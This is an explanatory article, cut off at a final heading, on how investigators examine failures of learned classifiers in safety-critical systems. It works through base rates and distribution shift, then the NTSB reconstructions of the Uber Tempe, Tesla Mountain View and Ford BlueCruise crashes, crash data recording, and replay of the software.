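# How failures of learned classifiers in safety-critical systems are investigated

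## What a learned classifier does and how it fails

A learned classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, using numerical parameters that a training algorithm has fitted to labelled examples. Carmakers use classifiers to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals to flag patients who are getting worse, and security firms to look for concealed weapons. These uses are safety-critical, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines the term, because a failure can physically harm people, property or the environment.

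A classifier is one part of a larger system. Other software turns its label into an action such as braking, and people choose its training examples and set the confidence score required before the system acts. When such a system fails, the first explanation is often that the AI misclassified something, which leaves out these other parts. For example, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, but that error alone is an incomplete explanation of her death.

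### Learned classifiers and rule libraries

To build a pedestrian classifier, engineers collect many street images, and human annotators draw a box around each object and label it, for example as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". The training algorithm runs the images through a neural network, measures the network's errors with a loss function, and adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce the loss. The National Academies describe the result as a mapping from inputs to labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and the finished network contains no description that a person could look up.

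A rule library is a list of signatures or conditions, written by people, that a program checks each input against. A hospital monitor might have one rule that sounds an alarm if the heart rate goes above 130 and another that sounds it if the systolic blood pressure drops below 90 (the numbers are only illustrative). A patient can be in serious trouble for some time without meeting either condition, so no alarm sounds. But an investigator can compare both rules with the patient's readings and see exactly why the alarm didn't sound.

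A learned classifier's decision rule is not written in lines of code that someone can read. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. It presumably did well on test photographs in which the bears also stood in snow, so its developers would not have discovered the problem from its test score.

Either kind of program can serve as a threat classifier, meaning one whose categories include a danger that calls for action, such as a weapon or a hostile missile. Many systems combine the two, using a learned component for perception and hand-written rules to determine what to do next.

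### One input, from sensor to human

In the Tempe crash, a person walked into the road at night, well away from any crossing, as an automated car approached at 45 miles per hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes stage by stage how Uber's software dealt with objects in the car's path.

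The car first senses its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which times the return of laser pulses. The lidar reached a little beyond 100 metres, a distance a car at 45 miles per hour covers in about five seconds. If a parked van hides the person, or heavy rain scatters the signal, the later stages lack the data they need. The software then has to detect the person by picking them out of the sensor returns as a separate object. If it fails to do so, the person gets no label at all.

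Uber's system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist, or "other" if it was unknown. The system also kept a track of each object, which is a record of its position, speed and category over time. This record distinguishes a person standing in a lane from a person crossing it. In the version Uber was testing, though, when the software changed an object's category, it left the object's earlier positions out of its next prediction of where the object would go.

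The software's prediction of an object's path depended heavily on the object's label. The software assigned an object labelled as a vehicle the goal of driving along its lane. It assigned "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and did not count them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still use their velocity to predict a path across the road as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

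If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the decision stage changed the car's speed or course. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a very abrupt onset of braking. For emergencies, it had built in a one-second delay, during which the system held off braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels 20 metres in one second. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

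If a car of this design hits someone and the logs show the label "bicycle", the software misclassified the person. But if it had still been using the earlier positions, it might well have projected a path across the road for a "bicycle" too. Uber changed its system after the crash so that it kept an object's history when the label changed. The same wrong label can therefore matter much more in one design than in another. A correct label can also arrive too late, or the one-second delay can hold up the response to it.

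The claim that "the AI misclassified it" is a hypothesis. To test it, an investigator has to show that the label was wrong while the car could still have avoided the collision, and that the rest of the system would have acted on the right label. The second step is a counterfactual test, which estimates what would have happened had one factor been different, and it is easier to skip than the first.

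Errors can also enter before the first sensor, through maps, databases and patient records. Santoro's opinion piece *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (2026) distinguishes cases in which a system relied on false information from cases in which it failed despite correct information. He argues that whoever maintained the data is responsible for the first kind, and whoever designed, validated and authorised the system is responsible for the second. The distinction is useful but coarse, since a failure despite correct information could still lie anywhere from detection to braking.

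### False alarms, missed threats and the base rate

A false positive is an alarm where there is no threat, and a false negative is a threat that raises no alarm. Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system raises an alarm or acts. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors if the scores of threats and harmless objects overlap. When an investigator finds that a real weapon scored 0.68 against a threshold of 0.70, the miss is due as much to someone's choice of threshold as to the classifier's error.

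Engineers describe the result with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A guard or nurse who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on both rates and on how common real threats are.

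Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *p* for the share of inputs that are real threats. Of all inputs, a share *sp* are threats that the system flags, and a share (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) are harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

If one stadium visitor in 10,000 carries a weapon, then 100 out of a million visitors are armed. A weapons scanner with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99 per cent each flags 99 of them and misses one. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 unarmed visitors, which is 9,999 people. Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, so the PPV is just under 1 per cent.

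Better sensitivity hardly improves the PPV, because even a scanner that caught every weapon would be right in only 100 of 10,099 alarms. Specificity matters more, and it would have to rise from 99 per cent to about 99.99 per cent before half of the alarms were correct. The PPV also depends on how many people carry weapons. On a test set in which half of them do, the same scanner has a PPV of 99 per cent, and a manufacturer could quote that figure in good faith while guards complained about the much lower PPV they saw in use. Accuracy is even less informative, because a scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99 per cent of the visitors in this example correctly.

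A large number of false alarms does not in itself show that a classifier has malfunctioned, since even a rather good classifier produces many whenever threats are rare. A guard who waves a flagged visitor through has seen roughly 99 false alarms for every real one, and anyone judging the guard ought to take that into account. However, sensitivity and specificity are averages, and a scanner might do far worse on people with laptops than on people with empty pockets. The overall PPV can then be a poor guide to one particular alarm.

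### When the data in use differ from the training data

A classifier's measured error rate holds only for data similar to the data it was tested on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an input and *y* is its true category, the training data follow a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), and statisticians group shifts by which part of this distribution has changed.

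The inputs may change. Fog and snow don't change which signs are stop signs, so P(*y* | *x*) stays the same, but P(*x*) shifts towards kinds of pictures the network rarely saw in training. Or the mix of categories may change, so that P(*y*) shifts while each category looks the same as before. If the stadium's owner sells the scanner to a prison where one visitor in ten is armed, its sensitivity and specificity need not change, but the formula above now gives a PPV of about 92 per cent. Finally, the relation between input and category, P(*y* | *x*), may change. Suppose a hospital ward begins to give many of its patients a drug that slows the heart. A pulse of 80, which used to be reassuring, can now belong to a patient who is deteriorating.

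Each of these leaves different evidence. An investigator can often spot changed inputs by comparing recent data with the training data, without knowing any of the true categories. A changed mix shows up in counts of confirmed cases, and a new threshold may be enough to deal with it. A changed relation is harder to detect because the inputs can look the same as before, so an investigator can find it only by checking new cases with known outcomes.

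The National Academies sort distribution shift by its origin. The training data may have gaps, they may come from a simulator that does not quite match reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common in use. The last of these causes errors because training minimises average error, which a classifier can achieve by doing well on common cases and poorly on rare ones. The committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or people in rural areas. These patients probably differ from the first group both in the diseases they have and in how their scans look, so moving the system to another hospital can cause several shifts at once.

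An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data. When camera images are compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so the training data have no clear boundary. Software for detecting novelty therefore compares the network's internal features, but a network that learns to separate known categories learns only the features it needs to do so. If size and outline are enough to tell cars from pedestrians, the network may classify a car-sized boulder as an ordinary car. The National Academies conclude that novelty detection will never be perfect, and controlled experiments have measured how much unfamiliar inputs reduce accuracy.

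A classifier with a fixed list of categories has a further difficulty, which is that it must give some answer. The network computes a raw score *z* for each category on its list, and the usual final step, the softmax function, turns these scores into probabilities:

P(category *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities must add up to one across the labels on the list, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Suppose the labels are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and a horse walks into view. If the raw scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 2.5 respectively, the classifier reports a bicycle with a probability of about 76 per cent. Subtracting 8 from all three scores, so that the horse matches every label very badly, gives the same result, because only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities. The 76 per cent therefore means only that "bicycle" fits better than the other two labels,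 even if all three fit badly.

Designers can add an "other" category, as Uber did, but they must then decide how the car should respond to an object with that label. Uber's system treated it as stationary. Designers can also have the classifier abstain when its highest probability is low, but a cut-off of 70 per cent would not catch a horse given a wrong label at 76 per cent. The National Academies discuss prediction sets, in which the classifier returns several labels with a guarantee that the true one is among them with a probability of, say, 99 per cent. This shows doubt between known categories more clearly. But the guarantee depends on calibration data that resemble the data in use, and the set cannot include "horse" if the classifier has no such category.

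### Why learned components fit poorly with safety engineering

Safety engineers traditionally list a system's hazards, write requirements for each component, build the component, and check it against the requirements. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, and no set of examples can cover every combination of inputs. An investigator may therefore have no written requirement to show that a particular output was a defect. The international standard ISO 21448 addresses harm from systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, and many failures of learned classifiers seem to be of this kind.

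Much of the National Academies committee's case concerns coverage and novelty. The committee adds that learning is statistical, so even a network with no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to classify new images correctly, and that engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting a large network's internals. Classifiers are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. A change too small for the human eye to notice led AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich.

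The National Academies compare the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which they give as 97.0 per cent, with an expected error rate of one in a billion for safety-critical systems. Three errors in a hundred is 30 million times that rate. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the ImageNet figure counts errors per photograph, whereas safety standards commonly limit dangerous failures per hour of operation, and many mislabelled images harm no one. Still, the gap is too large to close by collecting more photographs, and the committee says existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone.

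The committee wants engineers to build systems that meet the target even though their learned parts cannot, for instance by adding radar and lidar to back up the cameras. How much this helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. Six components that each err 3 per cent of the time would all be wrong together less than once in a billion cases if their errors were independent. But they are much more likely to err together in thick fog, or in front of an object that none of the training sets contained.

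Many current standards for safety-related systems do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it. A National Academies committee, whose account reflects knowledge at the end of 2024, partly blamed this on two professions that have different methods and cultures and seldom talk to each other. The committee also wanted an independent body to analyse the causes of incidents and near misses. Some fields already have bodies that investigate such failures, but they do not all have the same aim.

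### Who investigates, and what they ask

| Kind of inquiry | Question it asks |
|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What happened, why, and what would prevent a recurrence? |
| Defect investigation by a regulator | Does the product have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and should the maker recall it? |
| Military command inquiry | What happened, did the unit follow its orders and the law, and what should the commander do about it? |
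| Company review | What should the company change? |
| Civil suit | Does the defendant owe the claimant compensation or some other remedy? |
| Criminal case | Has the prosecution proved that the accused committed an offence? |

The NTSB carries out safety investigations of transport accidents in the United States. Under the federal regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, these are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and the NTSB does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. A statute also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. These rules allow the NTSB to work unusually closely with the companies involved. The group that produced the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit, and a technical adviser from Volvo, which had built the car.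 Investigators might struggle to interpret the data at all without such people, but including them means that interested parties help to explain the data.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and usually analyzes multiple incidents rather than a single crash. According to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency looks for a trend and assesses whether the defect behind it poses an unreasonable risk that may warrant a recall. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a full engineering analysis within 18 months. It can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier remedy worked.

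In November 2026 it did so for 2,895 driverless cars run by Waymo, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents came after the company had reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the NTSB is also investigating the same behaviour. NHTSA is asking whether the remedy was adequate, while the NTSB is looking for causes and safety lessons. Neither agency has to find that the classifier failed to recognise a bus. Some of the cars had slowed or stopped before driving on, so the fault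 could as easily lie in a later stage of the driving system.

A military command inquiry serves the chain of command, which decides how much of the result to publish. In February 2026, a strike killed 165 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Santoro, a preliminary US military investigation traced the strike to an outdated database entry that still listed the school as a military facility. If that is right, no improvement to a classifier would have helped while the entry remained uncorrected.

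Companies also review their own failures, and they usually have the best access to the software. They want to know how to fix it, which is slightly different from knowing why it failed. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own claim about its new system, and it doesn't establish which of the many changes made the difference.

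Courts examine the classifier only to answer a legal question. In a civil suit the claimant may have to show negligence or a defective product, generally on the balance of probabilities, and the parties can settle before anyone has established what the software did. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, often including what the accused knew or intended, so a jury can acquit the person behind the wheel without finding that the software worked.

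## Recorded data and the reconstruction of an accident

Investigators reconstruct an accident by working out from records and physical evidence what happened and in what order. When software was driving the car, the most useful record is usually the log of the software's outputs. Uber's test car in Tempe logged far more than an ordinary car does, and the NTSB published enough of the log for an outsider to follow the last seconds before the crash almost step by step.

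Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. The data came from the driving system, from cameras facing the road and the operator, and from a tablet on which the operator could report problems. At the investigators' request, Uber also played back the sensor data from before the crash. The investigators built their timeline from the sensor output and could check part of it independently against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had also recorded the car's movements. The two sets of data were consistent. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had interpreted the road, so the investigators relied on Uber for that information.

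### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from its left. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and from 5.2 seconds onward, the categories came from the lidar. The NTSB timeline lists only the moments when something changed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path | What the system did |
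|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Detected an object by radar and estimated its speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static; not in the car's path | Treated the lidar detection as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | Changed the category and had no history to use |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car | Kept the category and used the short history |
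| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static or along the left lane | Lost the history at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | Changed the category and had no history to use |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, next to the car | Kept the category and used the short history |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around the object on its right |
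| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Could no longer steer around it; began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

The car slowed towards the end because the software had planned, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. Someone with only the speed record might have concluded that the car was starting to react to the woman.

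The software detected the woman early enough but didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. When the car was 3.9 seconds and 74 metres from the point of impact, the system had already been tracking an object in her position for more than a second and a half.

### Why the predicted path was wrong

To predict where an object will go, software needs its velocity, which it can estimate from two positions and the time between them:

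*v* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Uber's software dropped the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her category, so it had only one position left and could not calculate a velocity. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. The radar had already estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but this didn't help because the software treated the lidar's detection 0.4 seconds later as a new object.

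The lost history does not fully explain the wrong predictions, because they continued when a category lasted for a few tenths of a second and the software had some history again. The software predicted that a "vehicle", and later a "bicycle", would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to such objects. The bicycle label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Someone walking at a normal pace moves about a metre and a half in that time, yet the timeline shows no change in the prediction after the 2.5-second mark. It is therefore uncertain whether keeping the full history would have been enough while the software still assigned bicycles the goal of following their lane.

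At 1.5 seconds the category changed back to "other", and the software again treated the object as static. The object was now partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to pass it on the right, the direction in which the woman was walking. Within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible. The software then detected an emergency because she was already in the car's lane, but it still had not predicted that a pedestrian was crossing the road.

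The one-second delay then began. The car was moving at 43.2 miles per hour, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the woman, judging by the logged speeds. A car braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, this is about 27 metres, even if the brakes reach full force at once. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, which gives about 21 metres. The car was therefore barely capable of stopping in time, and could not do so under Uber's settings.

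When the one-second delay ended, the system would brake up to its limit only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision, according to the NTSB report on the car's automation.

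### Learned behaviour and written rules

Neither NTSB report on Tempe states that Uber's classifier had learned its categories from examples. It very probably had, since engineers of automated cars were already widely using neural networks to classify objects.

The other mechanisms, including the discarded history, the assigned goals, the one-second delay and the limit on braking, appear to be engineers' decisions. An investigator can check such rules directly against the log. The car did not brake hard 0.2 seconds before impact because Uber had designed it that way.

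Both reports attribute the missing pedestrian label to the fact that the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk. The system did have a category for pedestrians there, since it could predict a path for someone it kept labelling as a pedestrian, although it did not assign that person a goal. The reports do not explain how the absence of a crosswalk could have affected the label itself. The classifier might have learned to expect pedestrians at crosswalks, or engineers might have written a rule that used the map. The published timeline is compatible with either explanation.

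If Uber had added thousands of images of people pushing bicycles to the training data, the classifier might have labelled this woman correctly, but the unchanged rules would still have caused the same trouble with the next object whose category kept changing.

### The operator and the probable cause

The evidence about the operator came from a camera facing her. Before the drive, she placed a mobile phone at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

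Comparing the video with the log shows that the driver looked down about six seconds before impact, shortly before the radar detected the woman, and looked up about one second before impact, when the software had just begun its delay. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The video from the road-facing cameras shows less than the operator could have seen. The pedestrian appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the video. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

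The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective supervision of operators, and its failure to do enough about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

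This statement omits the classifier, but the NTSB listed it in its findings among the limitations whose risk Uber had failed to manage. The reasoning is that a system under development can be expected to fail sometimes, so safety depends on what happens when it does. Volvo's own automatic braking could have been a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber later changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

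One can object to the NTSB putting the operator's lapse first, because it described that lapse in its findings as a typical effect of automation complacency. If operators typically stop watching, a company that relies on one operator has designed a system that will eventually have no working safeguard. The NTSB largely concedes this in its list of contributing factors. A probable cause is also not a finding of guilt, although prosecutors later charged the operator.

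### Mountain View and a thinner record

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X driver died in a crash on a motorway in Mountain View, California. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed when the car moved left out of its lane into a gore, the paved triangle between a main road and an exit lane. The car reached the end of the gore at about 71 miles per hour and hit a crash attenuator, a device meant to soften an impact with the concrete behind it.

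The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) used performance data downloaded from the car to establish that Autopilot was active. Its findings attribute the steering to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. They do not include a sequence of categories and predicted paths like the one in the Tempe investigation, or specify what the software identified as the lane.

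A reader has to infer which line the software followed from the car's movement and the road. A picture from a later drive past the site shows a faded lane marking, so the software may have followed the edge of the gore as if it were the edge of the lane. This is plausible, but something else, such as an error in combining successive images, could have caused the same movement. The NTSB considered the lack of striping in the gore and thought it had probably not contributed to the accident.

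Tesla's collision-avoidance systems did not detect the attenuator, and the NTSB says Tesla had not designed them to. With nothing detected ahead, Autopilot accelerated towards the driver's set cruising speed. A missing detection in a log can mean that a classifier failed to recognise something it was supposed to, or that it had no category for the object. An investigator needs to know the system's design to tell which.

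Although the Mountain View record was less detailed, the NTSB included the automated system in the probable cause. It cited Autopilot's steering into the gore and the driver's lack of response, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Perhaps the NTSB treated the two crashes differently because Autopilot had steered the car towards the obstacle, whereas Uber's software had failed to avoid a person who was moving into the car's path. In any case, the amount of detail in a log of a classifier's errors does not determine whether the classifier is the probable cause.

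### What ordinary cars record

Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. No federal rule requires carmakers to fit one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year could record such data. If a car has an EDR, a federal regulation sets out what it must store. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings per second to 10. The regulation still does not require any data about automated driving.

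An event data recorder (EDR) can show that nobody braked, but it may not show whether software was driving. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, for instance, requires a separate data storage system to record when the lane-keeping system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help to establish who was in control, but they do not show how the software classified the objects ahead.

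Recording anything more detailed is mostly up to the manufacturer. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows what this meant in two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night. The first crash, in San Antonio, killed one person, and the second, in Philadelphia, killed two. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain motorways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

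Each Ford had several recorders built for different purposes. They included the airbag module (which contains the EDR), a module for the camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and a module for BlueCruise. Two telematics programs also sent data to Ford wirelessly.

| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Last 5 seconds: 74.7 mph at impact, no braking | Last 5 seconds: 72.4 mph at impact, no braking |
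| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds of gaze data, one image of the driver | Last 5 seconds of gaze data, one image of the driver |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing from the crash | Last 2 seconds, plus low-resolution images of the road |
| Telematics on driving | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematics on driver attention | Ended 6 seconds before impact | Ended 23 seconds before impact |

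In San Antonio, the most important missing data were from BlueCruise. Without them, investigators could not determine whether the radar or camera had detected the stationary car, how confident the software was, or whether it had classified the car as moving. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the recording. The NTSB pointed out that the vehicle still had power after the crash, because police video showed its hazard lights flashing. The agency could not determine why the module had failed to record.

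The module in Philadelphia did work, and its data are the nearest equivalent to the Tempe timeline. Two seconds before impact, the combined radar and camera data showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and off to one side, apparently a car that had just swerved around the obstruction. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, they showed no vehicle. A stationary vehicle appeared only at 0.4 seconds, when it was 15 metres away, and the software gave it a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, when automatic emergency braking required a 5.

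An image from one second before impact shows the stopped car about 30 metres ahead, when the software was reporting no vehicle. The image is direct evidence of a missed detection, which the speed record alone could not have provided. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from the radar, since the camera system had found no threat. But the data do not show why the camera software missed a car that a person can make out in a small, dark image.

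As in Tempe, a written rule also contributed. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because Ford worried that it would mistake signs or bridges for cars and brake without cause. Both Fords were going faster than that, so a better classifier would not have made the cruise control slow down, although it might have triggered the separate emergency braking system.

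### Crashes that manufacturers do not hear about

Recorded data can help investigators only if someone collects them. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was active in the 30 seconds before impact, including any that killed someone or deployed an airbag. The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

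Ford's telematics programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, so they were poorly suited to finding crashes. In the Philadelphia crash, the car also placed an automatic emergency call, which reported the airbag deployment but not whether BlueCruise was on. These omissions resulted from the system's design, because the car already had a wireless connection and had detected the crash.

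How companies learn of crashes has a large effect on the national figures. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. These counts do not show how much more dangerous one system is than the other, because Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents through telematics, while Ford may have learned of two that way. The companies also differ in how many cars with these systems are on the road and how much people use them. The NTSB concluded that the database probably understates the number of crashes, which is a serious weakness for an agency that uses trends to look for defects.

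The NTSB had asked for better recording long before these crashes. In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, it recommended that the US Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand automated control systems, and that NHTSA require new vehicles with such systems to record that data. NHTSA later planned to propose adding data on partial automation to the EDR regulation, but dropped the plan in 2025. According to the NTSB, the European Union already requires recorders in new passenger cars to store the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The requirement began with new models in July 2022 and covered all new passenger cars by July 2024.

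In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. It also asked for a rule that such cars record at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. These records would show whether the software was driving. But the minimum list does not include the objects the software detected or the categories it assigned to them, which investigators would need to build a timeline like the one from Tempe.

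### What a log leaves out

Even a complete log is hard to interpret without help from the company that designed it. In the Philadelphia data, the field for the type of vehicle ahead contains the word "moving" during the second in which the software had detected no vehicle, because "moving" is the default value. An investigator who didn't know this might have concluded that the software had mistaken the stopped car for a moving one, which is a different error. The log also records that the software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but not whether the driver received it.

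Investigators often cannot open the data themselves. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the driver-monitoring module with a tool from its supplier that is not for sale. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither NTSB investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Commercially available equipment could not access the module behind the central screen. A manufacturer therefore has considerable influence over what others can learn about its product, even if it cooperates fully, as Ford seems to have done.

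Some outside checks are still possible, such as Volvo's modules in Tempe and the flashing hazard lights in San Antonio, but neither of these could confirm how the software had classified anything.

Some log entries also look like facts but are only the output of another classifier. Ford's driver-monitoring software classified both drivers as attentive throughout the last five seconds before each crash. In San Antonio, the same module's gaze data show that the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds of that time, in three glances. In Philadelphia, the module recorded that the driver's eyes were on the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence. The one image it saved shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she had likely been using her phone. If the module had stored only its classifications, investigators would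 have had no explanation for why two apparently attentive drivers failed to brake.

Recorded data usually omit the reasons for a classifier's output. Uber's timeline gives one category at a time, without the scores of the alternatives, so a reader can't tell whether "pedestrian" came a close second to "bicycle" or scored far lower. Ford's data do include a confidence value, but investigators can't tell from a value of 0 whether the cause was the darkness, the angle of the stopped car, or a lack of similar scenes in the training data. To separate such causes, they need the original sensor data and a working copy of the software, so that they can rerun the same inputs and then change them one at a time.

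## Replay and simulation of what might have happened

In a replay, investigators feed the recorded sensor data back through the version of the software that was running at the time. If this reproduces the original error, they change one factor, such as a threshold or the brightness of the images, and run the replay again. If the change removes the error, that factor is a candidate cause. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that companies hire to analyse failures, recommends recreating a failure from preserved data, configurations and model files. If the software controls a machine, the firm also recommends connecting the real hardware to a simulator.

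Investigators also need to replay the original images unchanged. Suppose that a replay with brightened images produces the label "pedestrian" where the log has "bicycle". This suggests that darkness contributed to the error only if a replay with the original images produces "bicycle" again. If it doesn't, something else differs between the laboratory and the car, and the darkness may be unrelated to the error.

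### What a replay requires

| Requirement | Why it matters | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Retraining changes the parameters, and with them the errors on particular inputs | The company has updated its cars without keeping the old version, or will not release it |
| Configuration | Thresholds, maps and sensor calibration also affect the output | Someone has since corrected the map or recalibrated a camera |
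| Raw sensor data | The software needs the images and laser returns it originally received | The car stored only categories and positions, or only small compressed images |
| Controlled randomness | Two runs on the same data can differ | Nobody recorded the random seed or the order in which sensor messages arrived |

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and reusing it makes the generator produce the same sequence. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and an image that arrives in time for one run may arrive too late for another. Investigators then have to run the original and changed settings many times and compare the results. If the original settings miss the pedestrian in 60 of 100 runs and the changed settings miss her in 20, the change clearly helps, but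 investigators cannot be certain that it would have prevented the miss on the road.

A replay also stops matching reality once the software does something different. If the changed software had braked two seconds earlier, the car would have been further back, and no camera recorded the view from there at that moment. The recorded data can still show whether the software would have recognised a person or requested braking. Uber's claim that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the Tempe impact partly concerns these outputs. To find out whether a car would have hit someone, investigators need a simulator that calculates the car's new position and generates matching sensor data. They must also assume what everyone else on the road would have done.

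### The effect of a one-second delay

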